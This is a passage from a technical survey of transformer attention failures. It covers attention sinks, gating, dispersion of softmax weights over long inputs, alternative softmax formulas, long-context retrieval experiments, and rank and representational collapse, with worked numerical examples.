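A head that puts a high weight on one position may still affect the output, because that position's value vector may be large. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks, whose value vectors are tiny, from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors are of ordinary size. A head that attends mostly to a broadcast sink adds nearly the same vector at every position.

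Suppose that a head puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on a sink $s$, that its output is no longer than $\delta$, and that no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. They show that

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\delta=0.01$ and $V_{\max}=1$, the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.03. A broadcast sink leaves a different trace. If $O$ is the matrix with one row for the head's output at each position, and $a_s$ lists the weight that each position gives the sink, then

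$$O\approx a_s\,v_s^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of the same vector. The diagnosis therefore requires measuring both the length of the sink's value vector compared with other tokens' value vectors and how close the head's output is to rank one.

In DINOv2-Giant, a vision transformer that turns an image into patches and treats them as tokens, the detected sinks formed two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in deeper layers had values of normal length and outputs of nearly rank one. Fesser and colleagues then altered sinks in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final representation of the image changed:

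| Change to the sink | Effect for a no-op sink | Effect for a broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Small | Fairly small |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
| Remove the attention to it | Large | Large |

A no-op sink contributes nothing, but removing it can still have an effect, as in the last row, because its attention weight moves to other tokens, whose values are not zero. The second row suggests that a broadcast sink's contribution depends little on the image, so even a sink with a substantial value may add something close to a constant.

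All of this evidence comes from vision transformers, in which every token can attend to every other, so a sink can gather information from the whole image before passing it on. In a language model, the first token's value can't depend on later tokens. If a head uses the first token as a broadcast sink, it therefore adds the same vector whether the meeting is on Thursday or Monday. A sink at a later position could carry information about the day.

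### Starved evidence or a failed match

A head that might have retrieved "Thursday" may attend mostly to the first token for either of two reasons. The right token may have matched the head's query, but the first token still received most of the weight. Or no token may have matched, so the head defaulted to the first token and contributed little to the output. The attention weights can look identical in both cases.

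The sink's score works as a threshold, the midpoint of the S-shaped curve that links a token's weight to its score. If we ignore all other tokens, the evidence gets half the weight only when it scores as high as the sink. The fixed bonus in GPT-2 fits this description well. In the worked example, the threshold was 6, the evidence scored 2 and the filler scored 0. One could argue that the head had singled out the evidence and the sink then outweighed it. But perhaps this head gives 2 to any word loosely connected with dates, and in training only a score above 6 reliably meant the word was worth copying.

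Lowering the sink's score in that one head would help show whether the sink had been blocking useful evidence. If the answer then changed from Tuesday to Thursday, and changed again to Monday when the note did, the sink had been blocking it. If the head instead began to copy loosely related words into the answer, the sink had been filtering those words out. Even if the sink clearly blocked useful evidence in one head, the answer may not be affected, since another head may pass along the day from the note.

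Both readings can be true at once. Training sets a threshold that works for most texts, and an unusual phrasing of a fact may score below it. The sink then correctly indicates a failed match, but the evidence should have matched. A better fix would be to make the evidence score higher, because lowering the threshold would also let in filler.

The share of attention heads with sinks is a poor guide to how much input a model ignores. The share rises with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, even though the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, is the strongest of the three. Barbero and colleagues think larger models need more sinks to keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together.

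### Repairing sink heads and removing them

If attention to the first token leaves too little for relevant input, then getting the affected heads to attend to other tokens should help. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) tried this on BLOOM, a family of language models from 2022. In four models of 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, between 31% and 44% of heads put more than half their attention weight on the first token on average. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, most of these heads put more than 80% of their weight there, but only three of the model's 384 heads exceeded 95%.

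BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, at a different rate in each head. The figures in the paper show that the collapsed heads have the shallowest penalties, although Schallon blames the collapse on steep ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 in the steepest head and 0.39 in the shallowest. The steepest head can give almost no attention to a first token that far back, so the heads that formed sinks may be the ones that could attend to it.

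Further training alone restored none of the collapsed heads in 15 passes through the data. This fits the gradient formula, in which training barely raises the score of a token that has little weight. Schallon then gave the heads new random query, key and value matrices, set their output matrices to zero so that they would initially add nothing to the model's output, and trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy, up from 242.

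The repaired model predicted its training text better, with perplexity falling from 16.99 to 15.10, but its perplexity on twelve separate test prompts rose from 21.45 to 28.76. It also began to insert web-page markup, picked up from the training text, into its answers. A version trained on general web pages improved on other web pages, with perplexity falling from 32.42 to 29.30, but also did worse on the twelve prompts. When Schallon also reset 14 healthy heads, perplexity on the training text fell further, to 13.90. So at least some of the benefit came from retraining heads on a particular kind of text, whether or not they had collapsed. Schallon didn't test whether the repaired model hallucinated less or made better use of a supplied document.

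In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment and removed sink heads. They scored each head by its average weight on the first token, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Switching off any one high-scoring head barely changed MMLU accuracy. They then removed many such heads at once, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, and tested the models on other tasks. The table gives the scores before and after removal.

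| Model | Multiple-choice average | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.128 → 0.084 |

GSM8K has school math problems that take several steps, and HotpotQA has questions whose answers require facts from more than one supplied passage. Llama-3.1-8B's scores also fell, from 0.491 to 0.445 on GSM8K and from 0.108 to 0.093 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA scores were low to begin with, so those losses are hard to judge. Qwen3-4B's loss on GSM8K is easier to judge because the model kept only 37% of its score.

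Sok and colleagues present sink heads as redundant, and removing heads chosen in two other ways lowered GSM8K scores even more. Still, if sink heads only ever attended to the first token, removing them should have lowered GSM8K scores about as little as MMLU scores. The table fits heads that are inactive on MMLU questions but active on other tasks, like the Llama head that is active on code. On MMLU questions, such heads would attend to the first token mostly because no other token matched, rather than because they were ignoring relevant evidence.

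### Image tokens that hold attention

Vision-language models, which receive an image as a series of tokens alongside the text, have sinks inside the image. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these sinks by finding the vocabulary word nearest to each image token's vector at every layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token that covers a phone maps to nonsense in early layers and to "phone" or related words after layer 20. Some background tokens, which the researchers call inert tokens, map to the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer, yet draw a great deal of attention.

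They had models describe 500 photographs and sorted the objects named in the descriptions into real and hallucinated ones. In the heads that attend most to the image, a larger share of the image attention went to inert tokens when the model named an object that wasn't there. Inert tokens may distract the model, but we would expect the same result even if they didn't. When a model writes "phone" about a picture without one, no part of the image matches the word, so a head that matches words to parts of the image will attend to an inert token instead.

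Their interventions favour the second explanation. They selected the 450 heads that gave the most weight to informative image tokens when the model named real objects, and increased those heads' attention to every image token, including the inert ones. The share of LLaVA's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.2% to 18.2%, with no loss on a score that also counts omitted real objects. In the newer Qwen2-VL, the share fell from 27.6% to 22.8%.

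They then added a penalty on attention to inert tokens, at four strengths. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object stayed above 18.2% at all four, ranging from 19.0% to 20.2%. If attention to inert tokens had left too little for the rest of the image, the penalty should have reduced hallucination, as more input from the image did in these models.

### Gated attention

A gate lets a head contribute nothing without relying on a sink, even though its softmax weights still add up to 1. The gate multiplies the head's output by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. Ran-Milo lists gated attention among the designs in which sinks do not appear.

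Results in vision transformers are more mixed. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with and without gates. Gates reduced the number of no-op sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but increased the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When the researchers gave the gated model a separate pathway for sharing information across the whole image, and added a penalty for using attention to do the same job, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53. Image classification accuracy rose slightly with gates alone, from 0.602 to 0.610. On two tests of labelling the regions of an image, one score rose slightly and the other fell.

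Those tests don't measure hallucination, and the formulas give little reason to expect gates to reduce it by themselves. A gate with a fixed value multiplies the head's response to a changed token by $g$. A gate near zero blocks the change from "Thursday" to "Monday" as thoroughly as a sink does, but the attention weights no longer reveal it, since the head may put 0.9 of its weight on "Thursday" and pass on almost none of it. Gates could still help if they are better than a sink's threshold at switching heads on at the right time. To find out, one could train two language models that differ only in their gates, edit their inputs in ways that should change the answer, and count how often each model keeps its old answer.

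## Attention spread thin over long inputs

An attention head can give too little weight to the evidence even if no single token draws its attention away. Suppose the user gives the model a whole folder of old emails that includes the note about the budget meeting. Every extra token, however irrelevant, adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so the weight on "Thursday" falls a little. Dispersion is this fall of each token's weight towards zero as the input grows.

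Say that "Thursday" scores 5 points more than each of $N$ other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$a=\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+N}$$

The weight is 0.60 among 100 competitors, 0.015 among 10,000 and 0.00015 among a million. Changing "Thursday" to "Monday" therefore moves the head's output about 4,000 times less in the longest input than in the shortest. For the weight to be one half, the lead must equal $\log N$, which is 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8 for the three lengths.

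The same arithmetic applies to attention sinks. In the earlier worked example, the first token had 98% of the weight. Among 10,000 filler tokens, it would keep only 4%, and a head that should be inactive would start adding an average of the filler to the residual stream.

### Why the weights must shrink

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that training can't prevent dispersion at every length. Their proof assumes a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a temperature $\theta$ above zero, where $\theta$ divides every score before the softmax (standard attention has $\theta=1$). Under these assumptions, for any positive number $\varepsilon$ there is an input length at which every weight is below $\varepsilon$ in every head that attends to the whole input.

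The proof shows that scores can't grow with the input. A fixed vocabulary supplies only finitely many starting vectors, so they all fit inside a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous functions, which keep such a region bounded. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't lie outside the range of what it averages, however many vectors there are. After any number of layers, then, every score still lies between two constants $m$ and $M$ that don't depend on the length $n$. The numerator of the softmax is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$, so

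$$a_j\le\frac{1}{n}\,e^{(M-m)/\theta}$$

Some designs fall outside these assumptions. The ALiBi penalty in BLOOM increases without limit with distance, so nearby tokens can keep their weight in an input of any length, though distant evidence loses its weight even faster. At an attention temperature of zero, a head would put all its weight on the token with the highest score, however long the input. Veličković and colleagues advise against setting a trained model's attention temperature to zero, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong token. The theorem limits only the weights of each head, and limits on a whole model's response need further proofs.

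### Many weak competitors or one strong one

A low weight on the evidence doesn't prove dispersion, because the evidence can lose weight either to many weak competitors (dilution) or to one strong distractor (capture). Ten thousand tokens that each score 5 below "Thursday" cut its weight to 0.015, but so does a single token that scores 4.2 above it, perhaps "Tuesday" in an email about another meeting. Doubling every score would raise the diluted weight to 0.69 but lower the captured one to 0.0002.

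*SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of capture in small transformers trained to judge whether every number in a list was positive. When a list contained the number 70, far larger than the numbers in training, an attention layer gave it nearly all the weight and the model wrongly judged the whole list positive. The models could still classify the individual numbers in such lists correctly. The researchers tried higher temperatures and several softmax replacements from earlier work, but none helped consistently.

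Changing the query can in principle help with both problems, because it can raise the evidence's attention score relative to those of competing tokens. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, tested this with bank logs that each contained one faulty transaction. As the logs grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, Qwen3-4B's attention to the target tokens, averaged over all heads and layers, fell from 0.46 to 0.04, and its accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. They then briefly trained the model's query matrices, and nothing else, on each log before it answered. The training task was to predict the log's own text, so it didn't reveal the answer. On the longest logs, attention rose to 0.25 and accuracy to 8.4%.

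Attention can't be the whole explanation. With the updated queries, attention was almost the same at 512 tokens (0.42) and at 2,536 (0.41), yet accuracy fell from 28% to 14.4%. A longer log also has more transactions to check, which would make the task harder even for a model with perfect attention.

### Changing the softmax

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $c\log n$, where $c$ is a constant that each head learns:

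$$a_j=\frac{e^{(c\log n)\,s_j}}{\sum_m e^{(c\log n)\,s_m}}=\frac{n^{c\,s_j}}{\sum_m n^{c\,s_m}}$$

A token that leads about $n$ equal competitors by $L$ then has a weight of roughly $1/(1+n^{1-cL})$. As the input grows, the weight approaches 1 if $L$ is greater than $1/c$, but still shrinks if $L$ is smaller. The logarithm came from an experiment in which a model of 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with the new formula could retrieve a planted fact reasonably accurately from inputs about ten times as long as their training inputs.

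A function called α-entmax removes weak competitors altogether. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied how it behaves on long inputs. Its weights are

$$a_j=\big[(\alpha-1)\,s_j-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. With $\alpha=1.5$, a token that leads all others by at least 2 takes the entire weight at any length. The table compares the three formulas, with $c=0.43$ for the scaled softmax and equal scores for all competitors.

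| Lead of the evidence | Formula | 100 competitors | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Softmax | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| 5 | Scaled softmax | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | α-entmax | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.026 | 0.00027 | 0.0000027 |
| 1 | Scaled softmax | 0.068 | 0.0052 | 0.00038 |
| 1 | α-entmax | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A drawback of these zeros is that if the evidence falls below the threshold, a small edit to it doesn't change the head's output, and training on that input doesn't raise the evidence's score through that head.

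Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models to look up stored items in sequences of 64 tokens, then tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times as long. At the longest length, accuracy was 3.0% with softmax, 26.7% with scaled softmax and 9.3% with α-entmax. It was 95.3% with their own version of α-entmax, in which each head learns how to rescale its scores with length. In a larger test, models of 420 million parameters trained on 2,048 tokens had to find a planted fact in 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was 0.8% with softmax, 1.2% with plain α-entmax, 75.2% with scaled softmax and 97.4% with the rescaled α-entmax. Plain α-entmax can ignore weak tokens completely, but that wasn't enough in either test. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that with fixed settings, it can keep too few tokens or too many as the input grows.

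How strongly to rescale is a harder question than the table suggests, because real competitors don't all score the same. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show that $\log n$ is the right rate in a simplified model. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive a more general rule. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens that score within $t$ of the top one, including the top one itself. The critical multiplier is

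$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

With a multiplier far below $\Lambda$, the top tokens share the weight almost equally, and with one far above it, one token gets nearly all of it. A few near ties require a much sharper softmax than thousands of weak competitors do. Three competitors that trail the top score by 0.1 give $\Lambda\approx13.9$, while ten thousand that trail by 5 give about 1.8. When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on inputs longer than those in its training, it predicted text best with a multiplier that grew roughly as the square of $\log n$ or slightly faster. In a small GPT model that learned its multipliers during training, the growth was closer to the square root.

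### Retrieval from a million tokens

The most direct test of dilution in a language model comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, to search a collection of short documents, each labeled with a random four-digit code. A query follows the collection, and the model must output the code of the document that answers it. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the tests used up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, while the query attends to the whole collection. Position numbers restart with each document, so unfamiliar position numbers can't explain failures on large collections.

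The table shows how often each system's first choice was right, in percent, on 400 web search queries from a dataset called MS MARCO.

| System | 500 documents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Scaled softmax | 95.5 | 74.5 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| Document-level sparse attention | 96.0 | 74.5 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |
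| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash, no extra training | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

The dense retriever, built from the same small model, turns the query and each document into single vectors and compares them one pair at a time. Other documents can't dilute its scores, yet its accuracy also falls by 75 points. Much of the decline must come from the task itself. The researchers chose 24 near misses for each query, and only the full collection contains all of them. A collection of 500 documents contains, on average, fewer than one of the 24 chosen for a given query.

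The gap between the standard model and the dense retriever is a better measure of the damage from dilution. It is 20 points at 10,000 documents. On HotpotQA it is 79 points, with the standard model at 0.5% and the dense retriever at 79.5%. Gemini's decline is weak evidence of dilution because Gemini stays within about four points of the dense retriever throughout, though Gollapudi and colleagues cite the decline as a sign that the collapse is general.

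The internal measurements are stronger evidence. At layer 19, where the small model determines the first digit of the code, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 at 500 documents to 0.01 at 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third because content from other documents replaced content from the right one. The model produced 78 different codes for 100 queries, so it wasn't falling back on one default answer.

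In the six heads of that layer that carry the retrieval signal, the median weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which lowers its odds against all the other documents by a factor of about 2,800. The collection was 20 times as large, which would account for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's scores fell relative to the rest. Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. The model processes each document separately, and the document's keys barely depend on the size of the collection, so the query vector must have changed. Most likely, attention in earlier layers was already diluted and had mixed content from other documents into the query vector. Dilution would then compound from layer to layer, and the simple formula for one head would understate it.

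Document-level sparse attention tests this by removing competing documents. The model ranks the documents by their attention scores at layer 16, and from layer 17 on it attends only to the top 256. With 10,000 documents, the right one was in the top 256 for 96% of queries. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 18.8% without retraining, which is good evidence that the number of competitors in the later layers had caused most of the collapse, although 256 is also the number of documents the model had trained on. *DashAttention* (2026) shows that averaging softmax weights across heads before choosing what to keep can reintroduce dispersion during selection. Gollapudi and colleagues add up raw scores instead.

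Scaled softmax recovered nearly as much accuracy, though it put only 0.019 of the attention weight on the right document. The standard model put almost the same weight, 0.018, on the right document at half the collection size, with similar accuracy (18.8% against 16.5%). Accuracy in these tests seems to follow the weight on the right document more closely than the number of documents. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts like an attention sink, raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only to 2.5%. The constant lowers every document's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't raise the right document's weight relative to the others.

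### At what length a model fails

The theorem guarantees dispersion eventually, but a model that learns large enough gaps between scores can delay it until inputs are very long. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head of two Gemma models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At that length, a head with a gap of 5.7 can give no token more than about 0.07 of its weight. But the largest gaps were 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. If those gaps also held on longer inputs, the theorem's upper limit on a token's weight would stay above 1, and so have no effect, until the input passed 2.6 million tokens in the smaller model and 165 trillion in the larger. A few heads with wide gaps may be enough for a model to find a fact.

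Experiments with ordinary softmax support this objection. On Vasylenko and colleagues' lookup task, the softmax model was still 97.8% accurate on inputs 64 times its training length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports retrieval accuracy of 96% to 99% with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler in the input.

Veličković and colleagues show, however, that large gaps require large query and key matrices or long input vectors, and they warn that large parameters encourage overfitting. *FocuSFT* (2026) adds that long training texts also dilute attention, so the model gets only a weak signal to focus on the relevant tokens, as the gradient formula predicts.

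Long inputs can also cause errors that aren't due to dilution. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on math, coding and question answering, and found that performance fell as inputs grew even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so that they received no attention weight. Dilution can't explain the loss in that masked test, but the masking itself, rather than length, may have caused it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* points out that masking leaves long gaps in the position numbers, which models never see in training. In its own retrieval test, masking the 32,000 tokens of filler cut accuracy to around 50%, while leaving the same filler visible didn't reduce accuracy.

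The kind of filler also affects accuracy. On MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% when neutral filler brought the input to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space brought it to the same length.

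## Keys and values that no longer differ

Key collapse and value collapse, in which different tokens get nearly the same key or value, can make an attention head fail even on a short input with no sink. In the earlier example of a note with a budget meeting on Thursday and a staff meeting on Monday, a head that gives the two days nearly the same value can't help the model answer when either meeting is, however much attention it gives them.

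### How a difference gets lost

In a simplified example, each day has a vector with two entries. The first marks the word as a weekday and the second identifies the day, so "Thursday" is (1, 1) and "Monday" is (1, −1).

An earlier layer may blend the two vectors before they reach the head. If each position's new vector is 0.55 times its own plus 0.45 times the other's, "Thursday" becomes (1, 0.1) and "Monday" becomes (1, −0.1). A second such layer produces (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). Every later head gets almost the same input from both positions, so its keys for the two positions will be nearly equal, and so will its values, unless its matrices greatly amplify the second entry.

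The vectors may also stay distinct while the head's own matrix discards what distinguishes them. Take

$$W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both original vectors now have the key (1, 0), but their values are (0, 1) and (0, −1). This head can find weekdays and pass on which day it found, but it can't attend to one day more than the other. If we swap the key and value matrices, it can, but it passes on the same value either way.

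Each attention head discards most of its input. In BERT-Base, token vectors have 768 entries and each head's keys and values have 64 (Cirrincione, 2026, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*), so a head's key matrix must map at least 704 independent directions to zero. Other heads in the same layer can still read what one head drops, but if earlier layers have blended away a difference between positions, no later head that reads those positions can recover it.

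*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) documents a strong case of a matrix step that hides differences between inputs, though not in an attention head. In the systems it studies, an encoder turns a graph (a set of linked items) into a vector, and a trained projection turns that vector into a token for a language model. The paper compares graphs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was between 0.42 and 0.69 before the projection and between 0.985 and 0.998 after it. Task scores did not reflect this increase. On one dataset, the system with the least similar tokens (0.985) scored 78.9%, while two systems at 0.997 and 0.998 scored about 85%.

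### Similar keys can still work

High similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that the difference between them is lost. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between a language model's internal vectors for "wife" and "brother", and 0.98 for "Paris" and "London". Yet the model continues "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently. The relationship words had most of their vectors in common. Three components accounted for 86% of the variation, and the rest distinguished one relationship from another.

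A component shared by all the keys does not affect the attention weights. Adding the same vector $c$ to every key adds $q\cdot c/\sqrt{d_k}$ to every score, and the softmax cancels it. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a query of (0, 3) gives them weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. Adding $c$ to every value only adds $c$ to the output. A useful test for collapse would therefore subtract the average key or value, then check whether the remainders vary in directions that the head's queries or the later layers use.

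Most published measurements skip that step because their purpose is to save memory. *CentroidKV* (2025) fed 4,000-token extracts from Wikipedia to a version of Llama-2-7B and found high cosine similarity between the keys of different tokens across layers and heads, especially among neighbours. It uses this similarity to store keys as clusters. *R-KV* (2025) also uses similarity between keys, to find tokens that a reasoning model can drop from its store. A rule based on keys alone would be risky in the two-meeting note, where "Thursday" and "Monday" could have the same key but different values.

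*KVCOMM* (2025) comes closest to measuring what an answer-changing edit does to keys and values. It put two different tokens after the same text and found that their keys and values were closer together when the tokens' starting vectors were closer together. Answer-changing edits often swap words of the same type, such as two weekdays or two years, so they probably change keys and values less than swaps of unrelated words do.

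### Three kinds of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for several effects that differ in which vectors become alike and why.

| Kind | What becomes alike | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | All positions in one input | More layers of attention |
| Representational collapse | The final vectors of two different inputs | Longer input |
| Contextual collapse | Particular tokens placed in the same sentence | Similar contexts and poorly trained token vectors |

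Rank collapse would make all keys and all values alike in every later head. Contextual collapse can do the same for a single pair of tokens, such as two years. Representational collapse affects the vector that the model uses to predict the next token, and can occur even if the keys and values of the input tokens remain distinct.

### Rank collapse

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without feed-forward layers or residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output). They proved that the vectors at all positions converge to a single vector if the weight matrices and the initial differences between the vectors satisfy a condition on their size. The matrix with these vectors as its rows therefore converges to a matrix of rank one.

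Let $r$ measure how far the vectors are from being identical. For a layer with one head, the size $r'$ after the layer obeys

$$r'\le\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,r^3$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the head's matrices. In the blending example the weights were fixed, so the difference shrank by a factor of ten in each layer. In a real head the weights depend on the vectors. Once the vectors are alike, all positions attend in nearly the same way, and the remaining differences in their weights are of order $r^2$. Those weights average values that differ by about $r$, which gives $r^3$. If the factor in front is 1 and $r$ starts at 0.5, the limits for the next three layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007.

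Trained models avoid this collapse mainly because of residual connections. Dong and colleagues ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on short biographies from Wikipedia, and all three collapsed rapidly without residual connections. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse in theory but didn't seem to help in this test. Dong and colleagues caution that removing the connections also gave those layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

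With a residual connection added to the blending example, the gap between the two vectors no longer shrinks, but they still come to point in nearly the same direction. After one layer, "Thursday" is (1, 1) + (1, 0.1) = (2, 1.1) and "Monday" is (2, −1.1). The gap between them has grown slightly, but the second entry has fallen in size from 1 to 0.55 times the first. After ten such layers, the second entry is 0.0025 times the size of the first, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.99999.

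The rank in this example is still two. Cirrincione proves that for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum, attention with a residual connection raises the rank, even without feed-forward layers. But rank counts independent directions no matter how little the tokens differ along them, so a head may be unable to tell two tokens apart in practice even at full rank.

Weakening the residual connection can cause rank collapse during training and then hinder its repair. *Force without transmission* (2026) weakened the connection in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters, which caused collapse. An extra loss term designed to undo the collapse produced a large corrective force, but almost none of it reached the attention weights of the layers responsible. Restoring the connection raised the rank again, but the loss stayed worse than in a healthy network. With the connection intact, neither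 a steadily rising penalty on large parameters nor larger starting values caused collapse. Full rank collapse is therefore an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer from an ordinary trained model, though a milder growth in similarity remains possible.

### Representational collapse

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text with a copy that repeats its last token. They prove that the final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that information about a token's position fades to zero with distance.

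The proof starts at the last position in the first layer. Both texts have the same token there, so the residual connection contributes the same vector. Only the attention output can differ, because one text has an extra copy of the token. Suppose all attention scores are equal, and the last token and its copy have the value 1 while all other tokens have the value 0. The text of $n$ tokens then gives an output of $1/n$ and the text with the repeated token gives $2/(n+1)$, a difference of about $1/n$. The same argument applies to each later layer.

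In exact arithmetic, the vectors could still differ by a tiny amount that a later step might amplify. But many models use a 16-bit number format, bf16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the last token's vector contributes 1 to the sum, the two results for $n=100$ are 1.010 and 1.020, which round to different numbers. For $n=1{,}000$, they are 1.001 and 1.002, which both round to 1. A model that must count the repeated token then gives the same count for both texts, so at least one count is wrong.

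Measurements on Gemma 7B fit this account. Barbero and colleagues asked the model how many 1s a sequence contained and compared the final vectors for sequences with and without an extra 1. When the sequence contained only 1s, the difference was close to the limit of the number format's precision at a length of about 50. With random digits, the difference took longer to shrink that far, which makes sense because an average of identical values hardly depends on how many there are. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

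The theorem requires the repeated token because, if the last tokens differ, the residual connection carries that difference forward and the vectors need not converge. The theorem also depends on its assumption about position. Barbero and colleagues show that when one set of scores alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the attention weights stay a fixed distance apart at any length. The theorem doesn't cover edits such as changing "Thursday" to "Monday" in the middle of a note.

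### The copying and counting tests

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. They asked it for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. Replacing the ones with alternating digits also helped, as did a hint that the answer was "not necessarily a 1".

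The correct answer in the first-digit and last-digit tests was always zero, which makes the effect of the hint hard to interpret. The hint may have helped the model retrieve the zero, in which case the digit had not been lost from its internal vectors. Or it may have made "zero" a more likely guess. Changing the final zero to a one would distinguish these explanations, since a model that retrieved the digit would change its answer.

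In the counting tests, Gemini had to add up a row of ones, count ones in two kinds of sequence, or count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly as the input got longer, whether it answered directly or worked step by step. In the addition task, it often answered 100 when the row had about 100 ones or more, which suggests it was estimating rather than counting.

Another possible cause, besides representational collapse, is that softmax weights add up to 1, so attention represents proportions more easily than totals. Barbero and colleagues prove that a transformer with no information about position or order gives the sequences 10 and 1100 the same internal vectors, because half the digits in each are ones. Real models have such information, but they must learn to turn it into a count.

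### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is the loss of sensitivity to some tokens as information from the whole input converges on the last position. To analyse it, Barbero and colleagues trace the paths by which a token can affect the final vector. In each layer, information either stays at its position or moves to a later one. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, the number of paths from token $i$ to the last position is

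$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

Earlier tokens have more paths. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 paths, the fourth has 3, and the last has only one, which stays at the same position in every layer. Each path contributes the product of its attention weights, adjusted for residual connections and rescaling, and the sum over all of a token's paths is an upper limit on its influence.

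An extreme case with two tokens shows how an early token can displace a later one. If the second position keeps 0.75 of its own vector in each layer and takes 0.25 from the first, while the first position can only keep its own, then 0.06 of the second token's vector remains at its position after 10 layers, and 0.0001 after 32. Barbero and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely many layers, in which the output depends only on the first token.

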